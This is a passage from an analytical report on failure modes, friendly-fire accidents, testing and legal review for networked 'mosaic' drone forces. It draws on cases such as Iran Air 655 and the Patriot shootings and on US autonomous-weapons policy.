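An enemy can create false data, for example by imitating a satellite navigation signal. Chen and Zhu warn that connecting networks gives attackers more opportunity to move between them. Their simulated vehicles recovered quickly from a spoofing attack that lasted six time steps. This is encouraging, but they measured recovery by how well the vehicles stayed connected, which doesn't account for irreversible actions during the attack, such as a drone firing at a false position.

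### Work that moves to the surviving units

Reassigning work after a loss keeps a mission going but leaves less room for the next loss. Suppose ten relay drones each carry 80 units of traffic and can carry at most 100. Whenever the enemy shoots one down, the software divides all 800 units equally among the rest. After two losses, the remaining eight drones each carry 100 units, so a third loss would overload all seven that are left.

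| Relays lost | Traffic per surviving relay | Traffic delivered | Further losses the network can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 800 | 2 |
| 1 | 89 | 800 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 800 | 0 |
| 3 | 114 | 0, if overloaded relays shut down | – |

After the first two losses, a commander who monitors only how much traffic gets through sees no change, because the automatic reassignment works as intended and keeps traffic flowing while the relays' spare capacity shrinks. The third loss then overloads all seven surviving relays at once.

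Whether the whole network fails depends on what a relay does when it receives more than it can carry. If the seven survivors each carry 100 units and drop the rest, the network still delivers 700 of the original 800. Engineers call this graceful degradation, and Chen and Zhu aim for it when full recovery is impossible. But a network that drops messages at random could lose an order to cancel a strike while delivering a routine battery report.

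A team can also run out of spares for a role without the crew noticing. In the strike-fighter example, a screen that showed "search: working" would have been correct both before the loss and after the decoy took over the search, but it wouldn't have shown that the team had used its only spare sensor.

Software can overload people too. Suppose three operators each supervise eight drones, and none can manage more than ten. If jamming cuts off one operator and the software splits his drones between the other two, each has to supervise 12. The drones still nominally have a human in charge, but neither operator can check all of his properly. If one of them falls behind and the software, after waiting for him, passes his drones to the other, that operator has to supervise all 24.

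### Parts that fail together

The three separate chains in the first example succeeded with probability 0.988. Now suppose they share one of their five parts, such as the planning software. That part must work, and so must the other four parts in at least one chain:

$$0.95 \times \left[1-\left(1-0.95^4\right)^3\right] \approx 0.944.$$

Sharing one part among the chains raises the chance of failure from 1.2% to 5.6%, although every part is as reliable as before. Adding more chains hardly helps, because even a hundred of them couldn't raise overall reliability above the shared part's 95%. Making that part 99% reliable would raise overall reliability to 98.4%.

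A command ship is an obvious shared part, but a force can also share less obvious ones, such as a line of code copied onto every drone, a map with a block of flats missing, or the satellite signal that all the drones use to find their position. A hundred vehicles from ten manufacturers can all run the same faulty program. The Pentagon's orchestrator would let vehicles of different makes work together, but it would also give them another part in common.

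Shared faults also weaken the estimates that favour distribution. Schimmelpfennig's formula and the calculation behind the figure of 0.988 both multiply probabilities on the assumption that failures are independent. If one update disables every drone's sensor, a force with ten sensors loses all ten. Grayson warned of a related danger, that of system-of-systems designs that fail "under the weight of their own complexity".

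### Containing a failure

The most direct remedy is to stop a failure at a boundary, which engineers call fault isolation. The ten relays could form two cells of five, each with its own 400 units of traffic and no way to pass work to the other. Each cell could lose one relay and keep working, because the remaining four can carry 400 units. A second loss in the same cell would overload it, but the other cell would keep working.

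Isolating the cells is sometimes worse than using one shared pool. After two random losses, there is a 44% chance that both lost relays were in the same cell, which then fails, while a shared pool would still deliver everything. After three losses, the shared pool has collapsed, but exactly one cell still works. Isolation therefore gives up some protection against small losses to avoid losing everything. It also limits the free recombination that makes a mosaic force attractive.

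O'Donoughue and colleagues suggest that a mosaic force could respond to disguised attackers by cordoning off an area and sacrificing the friendly systems inside it. The body does something similar when it walls off an infection in an abscess. The same approach to false data would mean ignoring drones whose reports look suspicious.

Faulty drones are hard to recognise. Suppose one drone in a hundred is faulty, and a test detects a faulty drone 95% of the time but also flags 2% of healthy ones. For every hundred drones, the test flags on average about one faulty drone and two healthy ones, so most of the drones the force isolates are healthy. O'Donoughue and colleagues compare friendly fire and other military failures to disorders in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue. An enemy who learned how the test works could try to make healthy drones look faulty. An isolated armed drone also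 needs a separate link to the operator, or the force can't call it back.

Diverse software reduces the risk that every unit makes the same mistake. In the example of the shared planning program, suppose the force has a second program that can take over whenever the first fails. If both are 95% reliable and fail independently, the force succeeds with probability 0.991, which is higher than with three fully separate chains. But two programming teams can misread the same instructions or use the same wrong map. If each program's 5% chance of failure includes a 1% chance of a fault that stops both, the probability falls to 0.982, which is still much higher than the 0.944 with one shared program.

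The calculation assumes that the force can tell when a program has failed, which is easy if it crashes but hard if it produces a bad plan. If the programs recommend different strikers, somebody has to choose between them. If some drones follow one program and some the other, their roles may clash. A second program is therefore more useful as a check before an attack than for issuing competing orders during one.

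Data provenance, a record of where information came from and how it has changed since, would help with the three matching reports. If every report names the camera that took the picture and the time, software can count the three copies as one observation. The record should also name the recognition program, because two cameras with the same program may both mistake the same lorry for a launcher. Sending the record uses some bandwidth, and an enemy who controls a drone may be able to forge it.

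Designers can reduce losses of service by giving some units their own backup. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a 2020 review, cites work on preventing catastrophic collapse with "reinforced nodes", which can keep working when cut off. For the relay drones, this could mean larger batteries or a second way to recharge. Such equipment adds weight and cost, and if every unit carries it, the force starts to resemble the self-contained platforms it was meant to replace.

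Spare capacity helps against overload. With 11 relays instead of ten, the network could lose three and still carry all 800 units. The commander could also reduce the traffic to 700 units before the mission, so that the original ten relays could withstand the same loss. Either way, the margin protects the force only if nobody uses it for something else. Software that maximizes the use of every drone will tend to assign an idle relay to other work, so designers need to make the reserve a fixed limit or give it a value in the score.

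An alarm should report how many more losses the network can survive, because the network keeps delivering 800 units of traffic until it collapses. For the ten relays, the alarm might sound after the first loss, when the network can survive only one more. The commander could then send another relay or switch off some video feeds. If traffic falls to 700 units, the network can survive the third loss, and an order to cancel the strike can still get through.

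## Accidents in linked weapon systems

In several accidents, crews of linked weapon systems shot at airliners or at aircraft on their own side after relying on displays or reports that looked plausible but were wrong or incomplete. Official inquiries have reconstructed how this happened. People, not software, assigned the combat roles in all these cases, but the accidents are still some of the best evidence of how information goes wrong between units in combat.

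### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system links its radar, computers and missiles and shares data with other ships. It gives each aircraft a track number so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, labelled it 4131. The computers matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131. They then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, asked for an update on 4474, and his crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the navy jet, but the airliner was climbing at about 360 knots.

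Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, may have repeated the mistake when he initially said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour. The official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Crowe's figure fits the navy jet's speed of 450 knots, or about 518 miles per hour. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that his account relied on the answer about the wrong aircraft.

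The reused number probably explains the answer Rogers received, but it can't explain why the crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter, because they had identified it as one before he asked. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The reused number can explain other crew members' reports of a descent only if they were also reading the wrong track. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that sailors under stress had misread the radar data. A 1992 thesis in The Black Vault's collection *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* gives more support to Rogers's argument about the track number.

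Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, could have held fire. He waited to fire until the airliner was 11 miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. If those were nautical miles, it would have reached the ship in less than two minutes. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, had correctly judged that it was a civilian aircraft because it was climbing gradually and emitting no F-14 radar signals. He assumed that the Vincennes's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture, so he didn't tell them. A faster data link wouldn't have helped, because he never shared his judgement over the network.

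The Pentagon disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. In a covering memo to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), it even told Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, to withdraw an administrative censure. But the defence secretary announced changes to the displays on Aegis cruisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. This suggests that the design of the displays contributed to the error even if the equipment worked as intended.

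Role names could cause a similar mix-up in a mosaic force. Suppose an operator believes that drone C is the striker and asks whether the striker is clear of the flats. If the software has just reassigned the strike to drone B, the operator will get an accurate answer about B but think it is about C. Asking about "drone C" avoids this, but the operator may then be checking a drone that no longer has the strike.

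### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were supposed to track friendly flights and had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier that morning.

The operation had several safeguards against such a mistake. Over the previous three years, the units involved had adapted their procedures separately.

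| Safeguard | What happened in practice | Result that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | Helicopters often went in first | The F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft in the zone share a radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for flights on their way there | The two groups couldn't hear each other |
| Aircraft use a special identification code in the zone | Helicopter crews kept using the code for flights outside it | The fighters' check for that code found no match |
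| AWACS controllers warn pilots about friendly aircraft | Controllers paid helicopters little attention | Nobody warned the F-15 pilots |

The pilots then flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye, but mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. The extra fuel tanks on the Black Hawks' sides contributed to the mistake. The lead pilot reported two Hinds to the AWACS, and a controller acknowledged the message without confirming the identification. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shooting, so the controllers had time to ask where the Black Hawks were.

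In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organisational scholar and army officer Scott Snook calls the gradual change in procedures "practical drift". Each group's habits made sense for its own work, but nobody checked whether they still worked together. The safeguards therefore gave much less protection than their number suggests. They shared a weakness because the operation had long treated the helicopters as an exception to procedures designed mainly for jets.

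The Air Force's accident board traced a "chain of events" back to the task force's failure to give its components clear guidance, according to GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviewed the board's investigation and found that it followed the rules on evidence and gave an overview of the facts, with a few exceptions.

Responsibility for the shootdown remained disputed. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998) reports that a court-martial acquitted the only officer tried, and that ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. GAO did not judge whether these measures were appropriate. The Defense Department had stopped GAO from interviewing key officials, according to a passage from GAO's review that appears in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*.

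### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Patriot can detect and classify incoming objects and fire at them with little human input. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the two incidents made up 18% of the system's engagements, which implies about 11 in all.

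The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in 2004. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria for classifying these missiles were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no good link to the wider air picture. They thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

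A neighbouring unit that had followed the Tornado for several minutes could have told the battery's crew that it wasn't a missile launched moments earlier. This may not be obvious from radar data alone to a crew that sees only a fast object coming towards it.

The second shooting depended more on automation. Scharre explains in his later book *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that probably didn't exist, perhaps because nearby Patriot radars interfered with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. The missiles hit the F/A-18, which happened to be in the area.

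The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy, identified friendly aircraft poorly and couldn't combine its radar data with data from other sensors, according to SpaceNews. The panel wanted troops to play a greater part in choosing targets. This would probably have helped in the F/A-18 case, where nobody intended to fire at that moment. It would have helped less in the Tornado case, where the crew decided to fire but had poor information.

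Training made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to fight ballistic missiles and had become less skilled at tracking all the aircraft around them. Even without automation bias, the crews were therefore poorly prepared to notice when the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile.

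### Friendly fire in 2024 and 2026

Better networks haven't ended such accidents. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

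The strike group had launched attacks at about 5 p.m., and its main data link failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement it was fighting, responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned more strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain told investigators that this change "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to object, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). His crew later believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and their system marked two of the returning jets as "unknown".

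Of these cases, this one most resembles a change of role in a mosaic force, but people ordered the change. The published accounts also do not say that the jet the ship destroyed was one of those reassigned. That jet was set up to refuel other aircraft, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and the ship's crew mistook it for a cruise missile.

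The equipment also gave the crew poor information. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date identification signals, missing displays and signals that the ship's system failed to match with shared radar tracks. The crew on duty didn't clearly understand which identification functions were working. Operators who wrongly think a check is working may treat the lack of a response as evidence of an enemy instead of looking for another check.

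At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer at the strike group's headquarters noticed that what others had identified as a missile was marked with the symbols for friendly aircraft. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might have come too late to save the first jet, but it would have reduced the danger to the others.

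The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor group cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The cruiser and carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully judge how investigators weighed the equipment failures against the crew's errors.

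The 2026 war with Iran included a confirmed case of friendly fire between partners. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*, 2026). The US Congress's research service also counts the three jets as losses to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

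It is less clear how the shootdown happened. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also says a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Neither government has published an inquiry that explains what the pilot saw, what identification signals he received or whether a controller could have stopped him. The case confirms that close partners can still shoot at each other, but it provides little evidence of whether a link between their systems failed.

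A US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Stephen N R reports in *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* that investigators suspected another US fighter was responsible but had not ruled out other explanations. Even if they confirm it, both aircraft were American, so the loss doesn't belong with accidents between partners.

### Drone boats that stopped or sped up

The drone boats tested in 2025 are closer to the equipment of a mosaic force. In July, during a US Navy test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, says two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, built the boats.

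Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and threw the support boat's captain into the water, according to StratNews Global's *US Navy’s Drone Fleet To Counter China Faces Major Setbacks*. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) adds that human error played a part and that the boats' systems needed to coordinate better with external software.

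A boat at 20 knots covers 100 metres in about ten seconds, much less time than people usually need to diagnose a software fault. The second boat therefore needed to be able to avoid the first, or stop for it, without human help. The press accounts don't establish why it did neither, or whether the boats were exchanging positions.

The Pentagon told Reuters that the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach". This is a reasonable defence, because engineers test boats partly to find such faults before anyone relies on them. The boats were not carrying out a strike or exchanging combat roles, so the collision shows only that uncrewed boats can endanger each other when their software fails.

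### From these accidents to a mosaic force

Designers can learn from accidents with older automated weapons, as CNAS (2017), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues in its discussion of the Patriot. But software didn't reassign a force's combat roles during a mission in any of these cases, so they can't show how often that would cause an accident. Such software might even have prevented some of these accidents. It could have given the Black Hawks the right code as they entered the zone, for instance, and told every fighter that they were there. But it could also have sent a wrong code to every aircraft at once.

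Inquiries also start with accidents, so they provide little evidence of how often the same links prevented one. The Patriot figure of 18% comes from two errors in 11 engagements, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Allied aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, so two shootings are about one per 20,000 sorties. The first rate measures how often Patriot engagements were aimed at the wrong target, while the second is closer to a pilot's risk on one flight.

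The accidents are more useful for finding dangerous combinations to test. A team could reuse a label, change a code on only some drones, or disconnect a unit that has identified a target as friendly, and then see whether anyone notices. The accidents make these faults credible, but only trials in which roles change could show how much more dangerous the faults become as a result.

### Normal accidents or failures of control?

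The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small faults can combine into failures that nobody foresaw or can understand in time. The parts are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and people have little time or spare equipment to recover. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

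Perrow doubts that more safeguards always help, because each one adds parts that can interact. He also argues that tight coupling requires central control and fixed procedures, which conflicts with the need for people on the spot to improvise when a system is complex. He therefore recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, including nuclear weapons, if their risks outweigh their benefits.

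Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes a more optimistic view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people, software and organisations that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works, for example when a controller has outdated information or when two controllers each leave the same task to the other. Designers can prevent many such failures by deciding what must never happen, assigning someone or something to prevent it, and ensuring that this controller gets the information it needs.

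Leveson analyses the Black Hawk case in detail, and it fits her view better than Perrow's. The last eight minutes were hurried, but the procedures had diverged over three years, during which an officer could have compared the helicopters' codes and frequencies with the fighters'. The Vincennes fits Perrow better, because a change of track number, a battle with gunboats and a false identification signal combined within minutes. Even there, a rule against reusing a number so soon would have removed one source of confusion.

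The Patriot shootings support both Leveson's view and Perrow's. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. Leveson's supporters can say that the accidents were preventable, since experts knew about the deficiency. Perrow's supporters can reply that armed forces predictably leave such problems unsolved, so it is unrealistic to judge a weapon by how safe it would be under ideal management. The Gettysburg's unreliable identification equipment, two decades later, strengthens that reply.

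A few accidents can't settle the dispute. Almost any accident looks preventable once investigators know which warning mattered, and this favours Leveson. But a long period without accidents doesn't refute Perrow, since he doesn't predict when one will happen.

A mosaic force would have some of the properties that worry Perrow. Its units could be combined in ways nobody had tested, and its reliance on speed would leave less time to sort out a misunderstanding. But spare units that can replace one another loosen the coupling, so the force would not necessarily be more accident-prone than a few large platforms. Much depends on whether commanders use the extra units as a safety margin or to sustain a faster attack.

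Leveson's approach would start with specific limits. For example, software could never reuse a drone's label during a mission, and no drone could fire based on an expired identification check. A change of striker could also take effect only after every drone had confirmed it, so that differing information would not lead both B and C to strike.

Perrow's warning about safeguards still applies to the rule that every drone must confirm a change. If each of 20 drones independently confirms promptly 99% of the time, all 20 do so only about 82% of the time. If jamming lowers each drone's rate to 90%, all 20 confirm promptly only about 12% of the time, and an enemy could block the change by jamming a single drone. Designers could require confirmation only from the drones that can fire. If there are three, all of them confirm promptly about 97% of the time in good conditions and 73% under jamming.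 When they don't, the safest default would usually be for none of them to fire until an operator has worked out which one is assigned the strike.

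## Testing, legal review and responsibility

The rule that no drone fires until the armed drones have confirmed a change of striker protects people only if it works, so armed forces would have to test it before a war. They would also have to check that a team following it can fight lawfully. Testers and lawyers know what to examine when the weapon is a new missile, but for drones A, B and C they could examine one drone, one role, the software that assigns the roles or the whole team.

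### What an approval covers

| Testers approve | What they learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | C flies, steers and explodes as its makers intended | A may send C the wrong position |
| One role | Any drone with a certain camera and warhead can strike a launcher | Two drones may both act as the striker |
| The assigning software | The software obeys its limits and finds good plans | Its map may lack a block of flats |
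| The whole team | These three drones can complete this mission | The team may have different members tomorrow |

Approving individual drones for specific roles is probably the most practical place to start. An armed force could require every striker to have a camera that can tell a launcher from a lorry, and let any drone that passes this test take the role. With 20 drones and 4 roles, this would take at most 80 approvals, whereas there are 1.1 trillion possible ways to assign the roles.

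A drone that strikes accurately with one partner may miss with another. Testers therefore need to examine the software that assigns roles and try out a sample of whole teams, as well as test each drone individually.

### How many combinations testers can try

A force of 20 units contains 190 pairs. With four roles, each pair can fill 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of roles, so there are 190 × 16 = 3,040 combinations to test. One flight with all 20 units tests 190 of these at once, so testers need at least 16 flights, and in practice a few dozen.

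Engineers often use pairwise testing, which tries every combination of two settings, on ordinary software. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that one or two settings were enough to trigger most of the faults they studied, and that no fault needed more than six.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that involves three units. Suppose unit A's camera can misplace a target by up to 6 metres. Unit B rounds off the positions it relays, which can add another 5 metres of error, and unit C's small warhead has to explode within 10 metres of the target. A can guide C directly, because the error is at most 6 metres. B can relay positions to C from drone D, whose better camera is off by at most 2 metres. A and B can guide a drone whose larger warhead tolerates their combined error. Every pair passes, but when A searches, B relays and C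 strikes, the error can reach 11 metres, which exceeds C's 10-metre limit.

To test every group of three units in every combination of roles, testers have to cover 72,960 combinations (1,140 groups × 64 role combinations), which takes at least 64 flights. Groups of six have about 159 million combinations and need at least 4,096 flights. Even then, testers may have tried some combinations only once, and a single trial would usually miss a fault that appears in one flight out of ten.

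Testers can also estimate the force's failure rate without trying every combination. If each mission independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. After 300 successes in a row, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 successes in a row.

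A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for relaying battery reports. If a failure means hitting the wrong building, then at that rate a force that flies 100 missions has a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Testers can't pick 300 missions at random from those the force will fly, because nobody has a list of future missions. Such a sample would show how the force performs on average, whichever arrangements the software picks, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which it does worst. If the testers instead split the 300 missions equally among ten conditions, such as fog, darkness and jamming, 30 successes in fog show only that the failure rate in fog is below about 10%.

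Rare arrangements may not appear at all. One that occurs in 0.1% of missions has only a 26% chance of appearing in a set of 300.

### Simulation, hazard analysis and last checks

A computer can simulate a million missions far more cheaply than an armed force can fly 300. A million successes would put the failure rate in simulation below about three in a million, but the rate in real flights could be different. In the French experiment with ten drones, the settings at which the group's behaviour changed were not the same in real flights as in simulation. A better use of simulation is to find the missions worth flying. Testers could pick the 50 simulated missions in which an explosion came closest to people's homes, then try those with real drones and dummy warheads.

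Hazard analysis starts with the harm and works backwards. The method that Leveson developed from her view of accidents asks how each command could become dangerous. For the command that makes B the striker, an analyst would consider four cases:

- The software doesn't give the command when it should. The enemy shoots down C, no drone replaces it, and the launcher fires.
- The software gives the command when it shouldn't, and B attacks beside the flats.
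- The command comes at the wrong time. B takes over before C has given up the role, and both drones strike.
- The command lasts too long. B keeps the role after the operator has cancelled the attack.

An analyst can find all of these faults at a desk, including those that would appear in flight only after a rare combination of events. The method doesn't show how likely the faults are, and it finds only those the analyst thinks of.

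Armed forces can also give each armed drone a small program that checks a few conditions just before an attack. It might check that the drone is inside its permitted area, that its approval is still valid and that its warhead is small enough for the location. Five yes-or-no conditions have only 32 combinations, so testers can try them all. The program limits the damage a bad plan can do, but it doesn't improve the planning software.

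If the checking program uses the same outdated map as the planning software, it will miss the same buildings. A separate camera check for buildings would avoid this.

### Testing again after a change

An armed force that updates its planning software every week and flies 300 test missions for each update would fly 15,600 a year. It would probably need a cheaper way to decide which updates deserve a full test. It could run the old and new versions on thousands of recorded missions and compare their plans. If the new version assigns the strike to a different unit in 40 of 10,000 missions, people can examine those 40.

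A new Pentagon software policy took effect on 8 September 2026. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which AI models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). The policy also connects operational evaluations to the automated process that builds and delivers updates, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports. This should make frequent retesting easier, as long as the evaluations include real teams of drones and not just the software.

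Changes to scores, maps and the list of available drones can affect how software assigns roles, even when the code stays the same. In the earlier example, counting search three times as much as the other roles moved the strike from C to B. An armed force that retests only after a software update would miss this kind of change.

A September 2026 memo by Hegseth on counter-drone equipment gives one possible rule for when to repeat a review. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo bars the armed services from reviewing a weapon's safety twice in the same "configuration and use case", except after a material change that adds a risk. That is sensible for a jammer that stays on the same roof, but a mosaic force could change its configuration several times an hour, so reviewers would have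 to decide beforehand which changes are material. Replacing a 2-kilogram warhead with a 10-kilogram one is a material change, while replacing a relay with an identical one probably isn't.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

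Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The warheads on B and C would probably pass, because small explosive charges are ordinary weapons.

A favourable review doesn't settle whether B may attack a launcher beside a block of flats. The people who plan an attack have to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including choosing weapons that reduce that harm. In the launcher mission, the plan with C's smaller warhead was still available and scored only one point less. A lawyer could argue that the planners had to use it, and another could reply that A's view through the smoke made C more likely to hit the wrong vehicle. The software's scores can't be used to settle this disagreement unless they reflect both risks.

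Article 36 applies less clearly to the assigning software. A program that chooses which drone will attack could be part of a "method of warfare", even though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. If lawyers accept this, they would have to review the software, and probably review it again when an update changes how it makes that choice.

A drone that carries only a camera raises a similar problem. Suppose an army buys D to watch traffic and doesn't review it as a weapon. Later, the software uses D to identify a launcher for C to strike. D never fires, but if it misidentifies a bus as a launcher, C may hit the bus.

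A camera that is accurate enough to find possible targets can be dangerous when used to decide which ones to attack. Suppose 2 of 100 vehicles on a road are launchers. D recognises 90% of launchers but also mistakes 10% of other vehicles for launchers. On average, it reports 1.8 real launchers and 9.8 false ones, so about 84% of its reports are wrong. This is tolerable if a second drone then takes a closer look. If C attacks on D's report alone, most of the vehicles it attacks will not be launchers.

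Under Hegseth's memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the necessary information, while passive sensors and other non-weapon equipment will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The lighter review saves time for a sensor that only warns people about approaching drones, but it would be a poor model for a force in which software can connect any sensor to any weapon.

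Approving equipment by function would be better. Lawyers and testers could approve D to search for vehicles but not to identify targets for attack. The assigning software would then treat that limit as a constraint, just as it could treat the commander's ban on strikes by A.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" numerically or require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any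 particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's requirements are mainly procedural. They cover testing and people's ability to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains that senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt.

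The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters a great deal for a mosaic force. The directive defines these as weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and they generally don't need the senior review. In the launcher mission, the operator selects the launcher and the software selects the drone that attacks it. The team would therefore probably count as semi-autonomous, even though the software chose a warhead five times as large as the one in the commander's plan.

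The directive does address the risk of this going wrong. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, defined an "unintended engagement" to include unacceptable collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. An explosion that destroyed the launcher and wrecked the flats could meet this definition. Designers have to reduce the risk of such accidents, but under the exemption senior officials may never examine how the software chooses the warhead.

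In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat the assigning software as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's test is whether a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and they object that people still apply it to the drone that explodes and not to the software that commands it. Their argument is a good one when drone A finds the target and drone C attacks it, because neither drone does both.

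Their proposed definition would still exclude the launcher mission, in which a person selects the target. Bondar and Mande add that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That wording would include the role change, but also a program that decides which drone to recharge. A narrower rule could require review of software that can change the target, the weapon or the sensor that identifies the target.

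In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also calls for standard test methods and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. It doesn't specify what the updated directive should count as appropriate human judgement.

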